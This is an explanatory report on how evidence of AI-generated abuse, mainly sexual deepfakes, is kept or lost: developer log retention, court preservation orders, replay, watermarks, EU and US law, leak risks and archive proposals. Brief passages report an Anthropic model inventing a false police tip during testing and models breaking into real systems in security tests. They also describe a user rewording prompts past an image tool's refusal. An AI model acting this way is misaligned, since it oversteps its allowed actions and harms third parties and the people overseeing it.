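Platforms can also stop a project without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, which immediately interrupted their work. One of the researchers was Laura Edelson, who later co-wrote the study of posts that vanished around the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook said the project's scraping endangered users' privacy. The researchers replied that they collected advertisements from volunteers who had agreed to take part.

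Even a weak lawsuit can deter a small organisation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate persuaded a court to dismiss X's case, but it first had to pay for a defence, and the appeal prolonged the uncertainty. After that case, a university lawyer may advise against a project that would probably be lawful. The European Commission's view that platforms may not use contracts to ban scraping helps researchers who qualify under the DSA. It is much less help to a charity collecting evidence for individual victims, because the DSA's access rules cover research into systemic risks.

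## What evidence do AI developers hold, and how long does it last?

Even a perfect copy of Dana's picture would not show how somebody made it. If the poster used a commercial image generator, the company that runs it may have a record of the request, and that record can settle questions that no social platform can.

### What only the developer can see

A social platform can identify the account that posted a picture, but a different person may have made it. The AI developer's generation record shows which account requested the picture.

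The developer may also have a record of requests that its system refused. A refusal produces no picture, so it leaves nothing on any platform. Suppose a user uploads Dana's holiday photograph, asks for a nude version, gets a refusal, and tries four more wordings before one works. The record would make it hard for him to argue that the tool had misunderstood a harmless request.

Earlier warnings on the account show what the company already knew about the user. The company's engineering records should show which model, filters and hidden instructions were running at the time of the harm, and therefore whether a safeguard failed or never existed. For example, outsiders could see that Grok undressed people in images, but only xAI knew which filters were on.

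Many apps pass their customers' requests to an AI developer's model through an API, a connection between two programs. The developer then sees the app's account, and the app's owner may be the only one who knows who the customer was. The owner of a nudify tool has little reason to keep that information.

### Thirty days, with exceptions

Three of the four large developers promise to erase a consumer's conversation within about a month of the user deleting it. Google deletes old conversations automatically but waits much longer by default.

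| Company | When it normally erases consumer chats | What it can keep for longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Data it needs for legal, security or anti-abuse reasons |
| Google (Gemini) | After 18 months by default | Chats that human reviewers have examined, for up to 3 years |
| Anthropic | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Flagged chats for up to 2 years, and their safety scores for up to 7 |
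| xAI | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Data it needs for legal, compliance or safety purposes |

The OpenAI and xAI periods come from privacy policies that ConductAtlas quotes. Google lets users shorten or lengthen the 18-month period, and if a user turns off activity saving, it keeps a record for only 72 hours. Terms.Law (2026) found the 72-hour and three-year periods still in place in June.

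The exceptions are of limited use to an investigator. Google stores reviewed chats separately from the user's account, according to a Google (2025) privacy notice, so they may not show who typed them. The safety scores described in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* record an automated system's judgement of a chat. After two years, the company can still know that its software flagged a chat but may no longer have the text or images.

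A bigger problem is that records last longest only when a safety system detects the abuse. Anthropic can keep a request for two years if its software flags it, but if the software misses it and the user deletes it, the record can disappear in 30 days. Records of the failures that a regulator or victim most needs to examine are therefore likely to be deleted soonest.

In Dana's case, the poster closed his account on the Tuesday. If he also deleted his conversation with the image tool that night, a company with a 30-day deletion policy could have erased it by the time she found a lawyer and identified a suspect a month later.

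### Business customers who want nothing kept

Businesses that build products on these models can often arrange even shorter retention. OpenAI normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs*, which cover xAI's business products under a newer company name, set the same limit. Both companies allow longer retention where the law requires it.

Under a zero-retention contract, OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. The one exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps so that staff can review and report them. This exception does not cover sexual deepfakes of adults.

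Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want zero-retention agreements, but a company that keeps no data finds it harder to spot misuse spread over many requests. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days if they used its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even if they had such an agreement, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). It later planned to let these customers store the data on their own servers instead.

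Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal about a customer's use, but none of the content. That may be enough to stop an abusive customer, but it would give a court very little evidence, because the signal could not show what the customer asked for or what the model produced.

### The order to keep deleted chats

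A court can override these policies. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright infringement suit against OpenAI, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most ChatGPT users. The Times and other publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats. If so, survivorship bias would cause the remaining logs to understate the copying.

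The order covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid accounts and most API use, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them", and the order created that requirement. The company stored the data separately, including conversations users thought they had destroyed, and limited access to a small legal and security team.

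OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. One user asked to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang denied the request, reasoning that a private company keeping records for a lawsuit is not government surveillance. That reasoning answers the legal argument better than the practical concern about privacy, since people had told ChatGPT about illnesses, debts and marriages. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

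OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts that the publishers identified.

The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. This main disclosure covered conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. It therefore included no conversations that began under the preservation order, which took effect almost six months later. The publishers may still need the chats that users deleted.

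An order for a case like Dana's could be far narrower. It might cover one account, or every request that used one photograph. But somebody would have to know which company to name, and the court would have to act before the 30 days ran out.

### A false police tip that the logs revealed

A developer can also find an incident in old logs that nobody outside the company has noticed. On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone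 who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

The website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them in October, and then found the submission in the site's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Those records held a message with no name or contact details. Anthropic's records showed that an AI model had written it and which instructions the model had been following.

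Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. If the company had erased its test logs after 30 days, the record would have been gone for six weeks by then. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. A company that searched its logs every week could have told them in July.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip alongside cases in which models ran commands on outside servers or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified the government agencies involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders must rely heavily on its account.

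A developer may keep the logs of an incident and still fail to find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three cases and missed a fourth, from January. Staff came across the fourth in August while preparing material to share with METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

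All these logs came from Anthropic's own tests and internal work. No customer had asked the company to delete them, so keeping them for months raised few of the privacy objections that OpenAI's users made.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company banned it. According to CP24 (2026), staff considered telling the police but did not, because they decided that the conversations did not justify it. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

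The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before it referred a case to police. The company argues that a low threshold would send police to the homes of people who pose no danger, which can distress them. That is a fair concern, and nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

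She evaded the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The provincial government told Seek Your Sounds that OpenAI representatives met provincial officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the account. The company asked for a police contact the day after the meeting.

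OpenAI gave police information about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use of ChatGPT, so it had evidently kept something from the account it banned eight months earlier. A preservation order would not have helped before the attack, because the police had no reason to ask for the data and nobody outside the company knew it existed. OpenAI has since changed its rules and said that under the new ones it would have referred her messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026).

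### When the repair removes the proof

A company that discovers a fault usually wants to fix it at once, but the fix can destroy evidence of what went wrong. In July 2026 xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, deleted customer data that its coding tool, Grok Build, had uploaded unnecessarily. In one test the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes. Customers would want their files deleted, but according to Axios, it remained unclear how many users the fault had affected, how long the company had stored the data and whether anyone had opened it. It may be impossible to find out unless SpaceXAI kept separate records of uploads and access.

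Changing a model has a similar effect. After xAI restricted Grok in January, a researcher who repeated a request from December would probably get a refusal, which wouldn't show how the earlier version behaved. An outsider who didn't save the original exchange can't reproduce it, because the company controls the only copy of the old system.

A fair replay needs much more than the original prompt.

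| What the investigator needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Companies can update a model without changing its public name |
| System prompt, the developer's hidden instructions | One added sentence can turn an answer into a refusal |
| Full conversation and uploaded files | Earlier messages affect later answers |
| Settings such as temperature, which controls randomness | A higher temperature makes unusual outputs more likely |
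| Random seed, the number that starts the random choices | A different seed usually gives a different picture |
| Filters and connected tools | A separate filter may have blocked or allowed the output, and web pages change |

Even with all of these, the output may differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A chip that handles many users' requests together may group its calculations differently from one moment to the next. The difference is tiny, but it can change one word of an answer, and each later word depends on the ones before it.

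Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model produces a forbidden picture once in 200 attempts, an investigator who tries 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. The investigator would need roughly 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A failed replay therefore doesn't clear the company. If the replay succeeds, it proves only that the model could have made such a picture, and investigators still need the log to connect the picture to a particular user.

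Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has publicly released. This makes a later replay possible if the company also keeps the matching filters and system prompts and lets somebody use them.

### Models that run at home

If Mark ran a downloaded model on his own laptop, no company has a log of what he asked for, so police would have to find the evidence on the laptop. Nobody could send a preservation order to the model's developer, and the developer's safety systems would not have detected the request.

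Some popular programs for running image models save the prompt, the seed and the model's name in each picture file by default. Social platforms commonly strip this information when someone uploads the picture, so the copy on the creator's laptop can be much more informative than the one online.

Replay is also easier with a downloaded model, because its developer cannot withdraw the copies people already have. An investigator with the same model file, photograph, prompt, settings and seed may be able to produce a nearly identical picture, which would be strong evidence of how somebody made the original. This only works if the user has kept the files, and a careful offender would delete them.

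### What provenance marks can add

When Dana has only the picture, she may be able to learn from an origin mark which company to contact. To create Content Credentials, the image tool calculates a cryptographic hash of the picture, puts it in a note with the tool's name, and signs the note with a secret key. Anyone can later recalculate the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the note belongs to that picture and nobody has changed either since the tool signed the note.

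The hash matches only the exact file, so saving the picture at a lower quality makes the check fail even though the picture looks the same. Many platforms also remove the note when they process an upload, and a screenshot never contains it.

A watermark is sturdier because it spreads a faint pattern through the picture itself. It can survive ordinary compression and some cropping. Someone determined to remove it can distort the picture heavily or run it through another image model, which redraws the details that carried the pattern. It may also be possible to copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph, which would help someone dismiss it as fake.

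A missing mark therefore proves nothing. A valid mark is useful mainly because it identifies the company that holds the log. The test by Rijsbosch and colleagues showed that OpenAI's and Google's marks can survive uploading, so a victim should run those companies' checks as soon as she finds a picture. A positive result in the first week leaves time to ask the company to preserve its record, which may have expired by the second month.

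### What the law requires of developers

The EU AI Act contains the closest thing to a general logging duty. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations using these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73(6), a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

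The rule only requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system, not to wait for their permission, so it could notify them in the morning and make the change that afternoon. The paragraph also doesn't expressly require the provider to save a copy of the old version. Some of this freedom is justified, because a ban on repairs would leave a dangerous system running.

Amendments adopted in 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, including the logging duties. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. General chatbots and image generators usually fall outside that definition.

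Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Article 55 sets no minimum period for keeping users' prompts. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA lets researchers ask for data but doesn't oblige OpenAI to store them.

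| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Minimum period for keeping logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 6 months |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Without undue delay | None |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
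| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None for users' logs |

The two American laws apply to developers of the largest models and focus on catastrophes. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A false police tip that ended up in a spam folder would almost certainly not qualify, nor would a user's violent conversations with a chatbot.

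A sexual deepfake of one adult falls even further outside these laws. If Dana's picture came from a commercial tool, the generation record's survival would depend on the company's own policy, whether its software flagged the request, and whether the user had pressed delete.

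## When does keeping the content do further harm?

If AI companies kept their records longer, Dana would have a better chance of tracing her picture. But the fake and the holiday photograph it was made from would also be stored in one more database, and some companies that sell image tools have left their databases open to anyone who found the address.

In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an unprotected database linked to GenNomis, a South Korean company that offered face-swapping and nudify tools. It held 93,485 images, according to the Daily Dot, along with text files of the prompts behind them and what looked like photographs of real people that users had uploaded. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1010* gives its size as 47.8 gigabytes. Anyone who found the database could have copied these files, which included much of what a victim's lawyer would want from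 a generation record.

*Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, 2025) describes a bigger leak of 1,099,985 image and video records stored without a password or encryption. Nearly all the files in a limited sample were pornographic. SAN's *Unsecure database exposes 1 million pornographic AI images, deepfakes* reports that several image generators used the same server, and that some of the pictures appeared to show minors or to be based on photographs of real people.

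A leak at Tea, an app on which women warned each other about men, is a closer parallel to a preservation archive, because Tea said it had archived the data to meet law-enforcement requirements on preventing cyberbullying. Fortune (2025) reported that thousands of images, including selfies, had leaked, and Tea put the total at about 72,000. The images were not described as intimate.

Staff can also misuse stored content that never leaks. In 2023 the FTC alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings from cameras in women's bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

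None of these companies was running a sealed hold with restricted access and an expiry date, so the cases don't show how often a well-run one would fail. But they do count against making every company keep more material, because the operator of a nudify tool, which may have the best evidence of who made a picture, may also be the company least fit to store it.

The risk also grows with the number of copies and how long they are kept. Suppose any store has a 1% chance of leaking in a year. If one company keeps Dana's picture for 180 days, the chance of a leak is about 0.5%. If ten companies do so, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%, and if one company keeps the picture for ten years, it is nearly 10%.

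### Why a victim may want every copy destroyed

Most people who contact Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline do not want to report to the police. They want the images removed and to forget that it happened, as its manager says in Forensic Focus' *Sophie Mortimer, Revenge Porn Helpline Manager, SWGfL*. Going to the police means showing intimate pictures to a stranger "with no knowledge of who else might see them". A victim could have the same worry about a platform's archive. If only one victim in 20 takes legal action, the other 19 bear the risk of a leak for evidence they never use.

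SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, has campaigned mainly about the copies that offenders keep. Its *Why Perpetrators of Intimate Image Abuse Are Allowed to Keep Their Victims’* cites an Observer analysis of 98 cases over six months. Courts made only three deprivation orders, which can force an offender to surrender and delete the images. Victims told the charity that knowing the abuser still had the pictures "keeps them up at night".

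An offender's copy is more dangerous than a platform's, because the offender has already shown that they are willing to share it. SWGfL wants a civil procedure through which victims who don't want a prosecution can demand deletion, but it also asks police to seize devices before suspects can delete crucial evidence. These demands are compatible if police secure the evidence before the offender's copy is deleted.

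Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 follows that order. It lets courts make image deletion orders, which require convicted offenders to put intimate images beyond use. A court cannot require irreversible deletion until the time to appeal has passed or any appeal is over. That part of the Act has not yet taken effect, and it covers only copies that the offender possesses or controls. The Act's 48-hour removal limit for platforms, which the government had promised in February, took effect on 29 June 2026.

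### Images of children

Survivors of child sexual abuse have objected to lawful archives as well as criminal ones. Monash University's *Handle with care* describes an Australian study based on interviews with 13 survivors and 11 professionals and on 87 anonymous survey responses. In a joint statement, participants said even lawful use of the images "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". They asked institutions to see them "not just as evidence, but as human beings".

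Some survivors wanted to know when an institution used their images and others did not, so the researchers proposed notifying only those who opt in. They also proposed making more use of Interpol's image database to identify victims and disrupt offenders, and did not ask police to destroy everything. The study is too small to show how common each view is.

The images also cause new harm when they leak. *The child sexual abuse material survivor as homo sacer*, a report on three women by Salter and Canadian child-protection researchers, calls such material "an engine of present-day stalking and harassment". AI has added another danger, because offenders train image models on existing abuse pictures or on the likeness of a particular child. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. A leaked archive could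 give offenders the images to train more such models.

Good intentions do not generally make possession lawful. US federal law has no general exception for research. Someone with fewer than three images has a defence, but only if they show them to no one except the police and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. In Britain a defendant can try to prove a "legitimate reason" for possession, but a researcher might have to do so at a criminal trial, a risk few universities would accept.

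The law mostly limits handling of the images to police and prosecutors. The *Online Safety Act 2023* added a defence for staff of the British regulator, Ofcom. The Internet Watch Foundation is one of a few organisations in the world licensed to search for the material, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. American platforms may keep what they have reported, for limited purposes and under the reporting duty's storage rules.

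People who are not legally allowed to view suspected images can work with hashes, or send the images to someone who is. British border officers use hash matching to avoid unnecessary viewing. Police keep millions of known abuse files in a national database, and a scan takes about 15 seconds to check whether a phone contains any of them. The officer receives an alert without seeing the picture. The scan cannot find abuse images that police have never catalogued, so it would miss someone carrying only newly made ones.

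### How Stanford researchers audited images they could not view

The German non-profit LAION compiled LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) tried to find out how much child sexual abuse material the list linked to.

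Thiel explains in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the work began in about September 2023, after an outside party told the Stanford Internet Observatory team about suspicious content and said nobody had acted on it. Most American institutions, including Thiel's, are not allowed to view such images to verify them, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

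The researchers therefore submitted web addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which compared the images' perceptual hashes with those of known abuse material. They also used cryptographic hashes to look for exact matches.

Hashes of known images could not reveal new ones, so the team used a nearest-neighbour search. This method represents each image as a list of numbers, and similar images have similar lists. A researcher can find the entries closest to a known abuse image without opening any of them. Software classifiers helped identify other candidates, and outside organisations checked them.

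404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected instances. Outside checks confirmed about a third. The rest may also have been real, but a similarity score could not confirm what they showed.

The true number was probably higher, because PhotoDNA could check only pictures that were still online. If a website had removed an abuse image in 2022, the audit would have missed it, even though a developer who downloaded the collection earlier might still have had a copy and trained a model on it.

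LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that a new version appeared the following year with thousands of links removed. LAION had matched its list against lists from child-protection groups, so it did not have to inspect the images itself. The withdrawal could not delete copies that people had already downloaded or undo the training of existing models. It also made the original list harder for anyone repeating the audit to get.

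### When testing an AI model creates illegal images

To find out whether an image generator will produce abuse material, a tester has to try to make it do so, and may commit a crime by succeeding. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tried to test for this. Developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked.

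The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they authorise. It covers tests for sexual deepfakes of adults and extreme pornography as well as child abuse material. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which welcomed the plan in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025).

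The power to make these rules took effect on 29 June 2026, but the Act alone does not protect any tester. Ministers must first make regulations and then authorise the person or organisation. They can attach conditions, suspend an authorisation and make it a crime to breach the conditions.

The law is less clear about what testers may keep. An earlier clause expressly covered "the retention of information" in connection with tests, according to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament. The final Act refers more generally to activities carried out in connection with testing. The regulations could therefore let testers keep an illegal output as proof that a safeguard had failed, or require them to destroy it at once and record only the result. In the second case, a regulator would have to rely on the tester's account of what the output showed.

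The Act also makes it a crime to possess an AI model optimised for making child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have defences, but an ordinary researcher cannot legally keep such a model for later study, even on a computer that contains no abuse images.

### What European data-protection law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a victim some power over whether a company deletes or keeps her picture. A fake nude of an identifiable woman is her personal data, even though the scene never happened.

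| GDPR provision | What it says | What it could mean for Dana's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Keep no more personal data than the purpose needs, and for no longer | A company needs a specific reason and an end date |
| Article 17(1) | A person can have data erased if, for example, the company no longer needs them or processed them unlawfully | Dana can ask for the stored copy to be destroyed |
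| Article 17(3) | Erasure does not apply where a company needs the data for legal claims, a legal duty or certain research | The company may be able to refuse |
| Article 18 | A person can sometimes have data stored but not otherwise used | Dana can ask for the copy to be locked away |
| Article 89 | Research needs safeguards, such as replacing names with codes | A research team must remove whatever identifying detail it can |

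Article 18 comes close to giving victims a sealed hold on request. If a company has processed Dana's data unlawfully, she can oppose erasure and ask it to restrict use of the data instead. She can also do so if the company no longer needs the picture but she needs it for a legal claim. The company may then store the picture, but can otherwise use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights, or for an important public interest.

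A restriction request cannot bring back a file that the company has already erased, and Dana may not know in the first week that she will need the file. A reporting form that offered both erasure and restriction would help, since few victims will have heard of Article 18.

As written, the exception for legal claims does not require the claim to belong to the company or the person shown, so a company could use it to keep a file that Mark needs for his defence. The company would have more trouble using it to keep every removed picture indefinitely in case somebody sued.

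The research exception is also limited. It applies only if erasing the data would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one picture from a random sample of 20,000 would hardly change an estimate of how common deepfakes are. If most of the people in the worst pictures asked for erasure, the sample could become badly biased, and researchers would have a stronger case for keeping those pictures. Even then, the exception would permit a company to refuse erasure but would not oblige it to keep anything for a researcher.

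On 17 September 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines have sections on reports of illegal content, complaints, recommender systems and children, but none on researchers' access to data under Article 40 of the DSA. The EDPB does call on the authorities that enforce the two laws to consult each other. Researchers who want removed deepfakes must still work out the privacy safeguards for each application.

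Under the draft published a year earlier, complaint systems must respect the limits on how much data companies collect and how long they store it, and companies should state their retention periods, according to Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA/GDPR interplay* (2025), a law firm's summary. That favours deleting content by a published date over keeping it indefinitely, though it doesn't establish whether 90 days or a year is the right period.

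### Would hashes and metadata be enough?

A common compromise is to erase the picture and keep its hashes and metadata. Suppose the platform does this with Dana's picture, and over the next six months its filter finds 14 probable copies from nine accounts. The record would be enough to answer only some of the questions that matter to her.

| Question | Can hashes and metadata answer it? |
|---|---|
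| Has the picture reappeared? | Yes for exact copies, and often for lightly altered ones |
| When, and how often? | Yes, on services that check for the hash |
| Which account posted it? | Yes, if the platform kept the account records |
| Did the platform meet its deadline? | Yes |
| Is the picture synthetic? | No |
| Whom does it show? | No, although the record may contain the name that somebody reported |
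| Was the removal correct? | No |

A hash may be enough for a victim who only wants the picture to stay offline, but it is much less useful in a dispute. If Mark says the removed picture showed another woman, or was a joke with no nudity, the hash cannot prove him wrong.

An auditor has the same problem. If moderators labelled 1,000 items as sexual deepfakes, the auditor could not tell from the hashes whether any were really breastfeeding photographs, news pictures or images that an adult performer had agreed to publish. A wrong decision may also spread, because other platforms that receive the hash can automatically block the same harmless picture.

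A platform could learn more about a file before erasing it by checking for OpenAI's or Google's watermark, running a detector and writing a description of what the picture showed. But once the file was gone, nobody could repeat the tests later with a better detector, or check whether the moderator's description or label was mistaken.

Hashes also don't help with abuse that nobody has recorded before. Ofcom rules due to take effect in February 2027, if Parliament approves them, would require large platforms to look for child abuse images that have no existing hash, though only in publicly shared content (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Someone with legal authority will need real examples to check that the detection tools work.

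Keeping only metadata doesn't remove the privacy risk either. If a table listing Dana's name beside "synthetic nudity" leaked, strangers would learn what had happened to her and might look for the picture.

### The surveillance objection

Requiring platforms to keep removed content can also help governments monitor people. India's retention rule covers posts that the government has ordered platforms to remove, along with associated records. An official who wanted to identify a critic could order a post removed and then use separate legal powers to demand the records. The critic would have been better protected if the platform had kept nothing.

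A broad rule would also cover a lot of material. At the rate YouTube was removing videos in early 2020, requiring it to keep each one for 180 days would mean storing about 12 million at any time, many of them spam.

The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), an American organisation, supports fast removal. But NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* warns that the Act could push platforms to scan private messages and cloud storage, and that this could "ultimately compromise survivor privacy". The warning does not mention retained copies. However, if platforms did scan those places, a retention duty could add whatever they removed to an archive that the police can demand.

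The simplest reply is to limit what the duty covers. If it had applied only to violent or graphic content, it would have covered about 1.4 million of the 12 million YouTube videos. A rule for reported sexual deepfakes could be much narrower still, and need not require companies to scan anything. The risk is that a legislature later adds other categories, such as political posts, which a company could easily include once it has built the archive.

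A fixed expiry date limits how much a thief or a government can take at once, provided officials cannot keep extending it. The order that made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations is a warning, because it affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Splitting the encryption key gives more protection against theft and curious staff. The platform encrypts the picture, keeps one part of the key and gives the other to an independent body. Neither can open the picture alone, and destroying either part makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. A court with power over both holders could still order them to unlock the picture, and someone authorised to open it could still photograph the screen.

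Giving the victim a say answers much of the objection about consent. She could choose either erasure or a hold, and could switch from a hold to erasure later. But an abusive partner might pressure her into choosing erasure, and two people in the same picture might disagree about which to choose.

The remaining conflict is between a victim who wants the file gone and someone else who needs it. Suppose Dana asks for erasure in the second week, before she suspects anyone, and accuses Mark in the sixth. If he is innocent, the erased file might have led to the real poster. But in the second week he does not know he needs it, and the company has no legal claim to cite as a reason for keeping it. Keeping the file for a few months would protect him, but Dana would have to live with a copy she never wanted and trust the company not to lose it.

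There is a reasonable case for asking a victim to let her picture be kept when another person could be falsely convicted without it, especially if very few people can open the file. The case is much weaker when the only purpose is research, because researchers can usually study a sample that leaves her picture out.

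## What arrangement would allow fast removal and keep the evidence?

Most proposals for keeping removed content come from people who investigate war crimes. They accept that platforms should hide harmful posts quickly, and disagree mainly about who should hold the copies.

### An independent archive, or several

Human Rights Watch proposed in 2020 that platforms hand removed posts to a new nongovernmental body, which would work like a "restricted-access research library". The body would take publicly posted material that companies class as terrorist or violently extremist, and other possible evidence of serious international crimes. Police, UN investigators, journalists, academics and local rights groups could apply to see it. Human Rights Watch's *When War Crimes Evidence Disappears* (2022) similarly argued, about Ukraine, that companies may be right to block such posts from public view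 but should still preserve them.

The nearest existing model is NCMEC, the American child-protection centre, which can legally hold child abuse images indefinitely. Human Rights Watch wanted a new archive that, unlike NCMEC, would have no statutory tie to any one government and would not automatically alert the police. A child-protection worker had told Human Rights Watch that NCMEC sometimes listed lawful pictures as abuse and wrongly reported people, who could then come under surveillance.

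Such an archive could offer wide access and, if based in the right country, resist political pressure better than a company could. But it would hold only what companies sent it, and it would create a second copy of everything they sent. Human Rights Watch left some difficult questions to a later consultation, including how specific a request must be, which matters because nobody can name a post that software removed before anyone saw it.

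One precedent it cites is Guatemala's police archive. In 2005 the government decided to open the archive's nearly five miles of documents to the public, including the names and photographs of people the police had arrested. Kate Doyle, an analyst, defended that kind of openness by arguing that a society's right to know its history may override an individual's privacy. That is a good argument for opening the files of an abusive police force, but it does little to justify keeping a fake nude of Dana.

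*Digital Lockers*, a report from the Human Rights Center at Berkeley, compares five models for evidence archives. According to Al Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, existing archives differ in who holds the content, who submits it, whether the law compels companies to preserve it, and who can view it. The article recommends letting rights groups request preservation, because governments are often implicated in war crimes.

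Alexa Koenig, whose team wrote the Berkeley report, told Thompson in *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence* that campaigners had once wanted a single collection open to everyone. Lawyers objected that it could get people killed, she said, and the idea gave way to separate archives for public memory, legal evidence and social science. Separate archives would suit AI-made content too, since someone studying fake investment advertisements doesn't need access to intimate pictures.

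### Storage by the platform, a court or a regulator

Judges at the International Criminal Court told Koenig's team that they would prefer to get posts directly from the company, with the metadata intact and a clear chain of custody. ELAC, an Oxford institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict, argues by contrast that private companies should not keep this evidence and do not want to.

The reason to use the platform to keep the evidence anyway is that it has everything when it removes the content. An outsider's copy is always less complete and easier to fake. According to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), moderators sometimes ask users who submit a screen recording to refresh the page while recording, to rule out an edited page. Refreshing doesn't expose a fake account that imitates somebody's name and picture, but the platform's records do because they identify the account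 itself.

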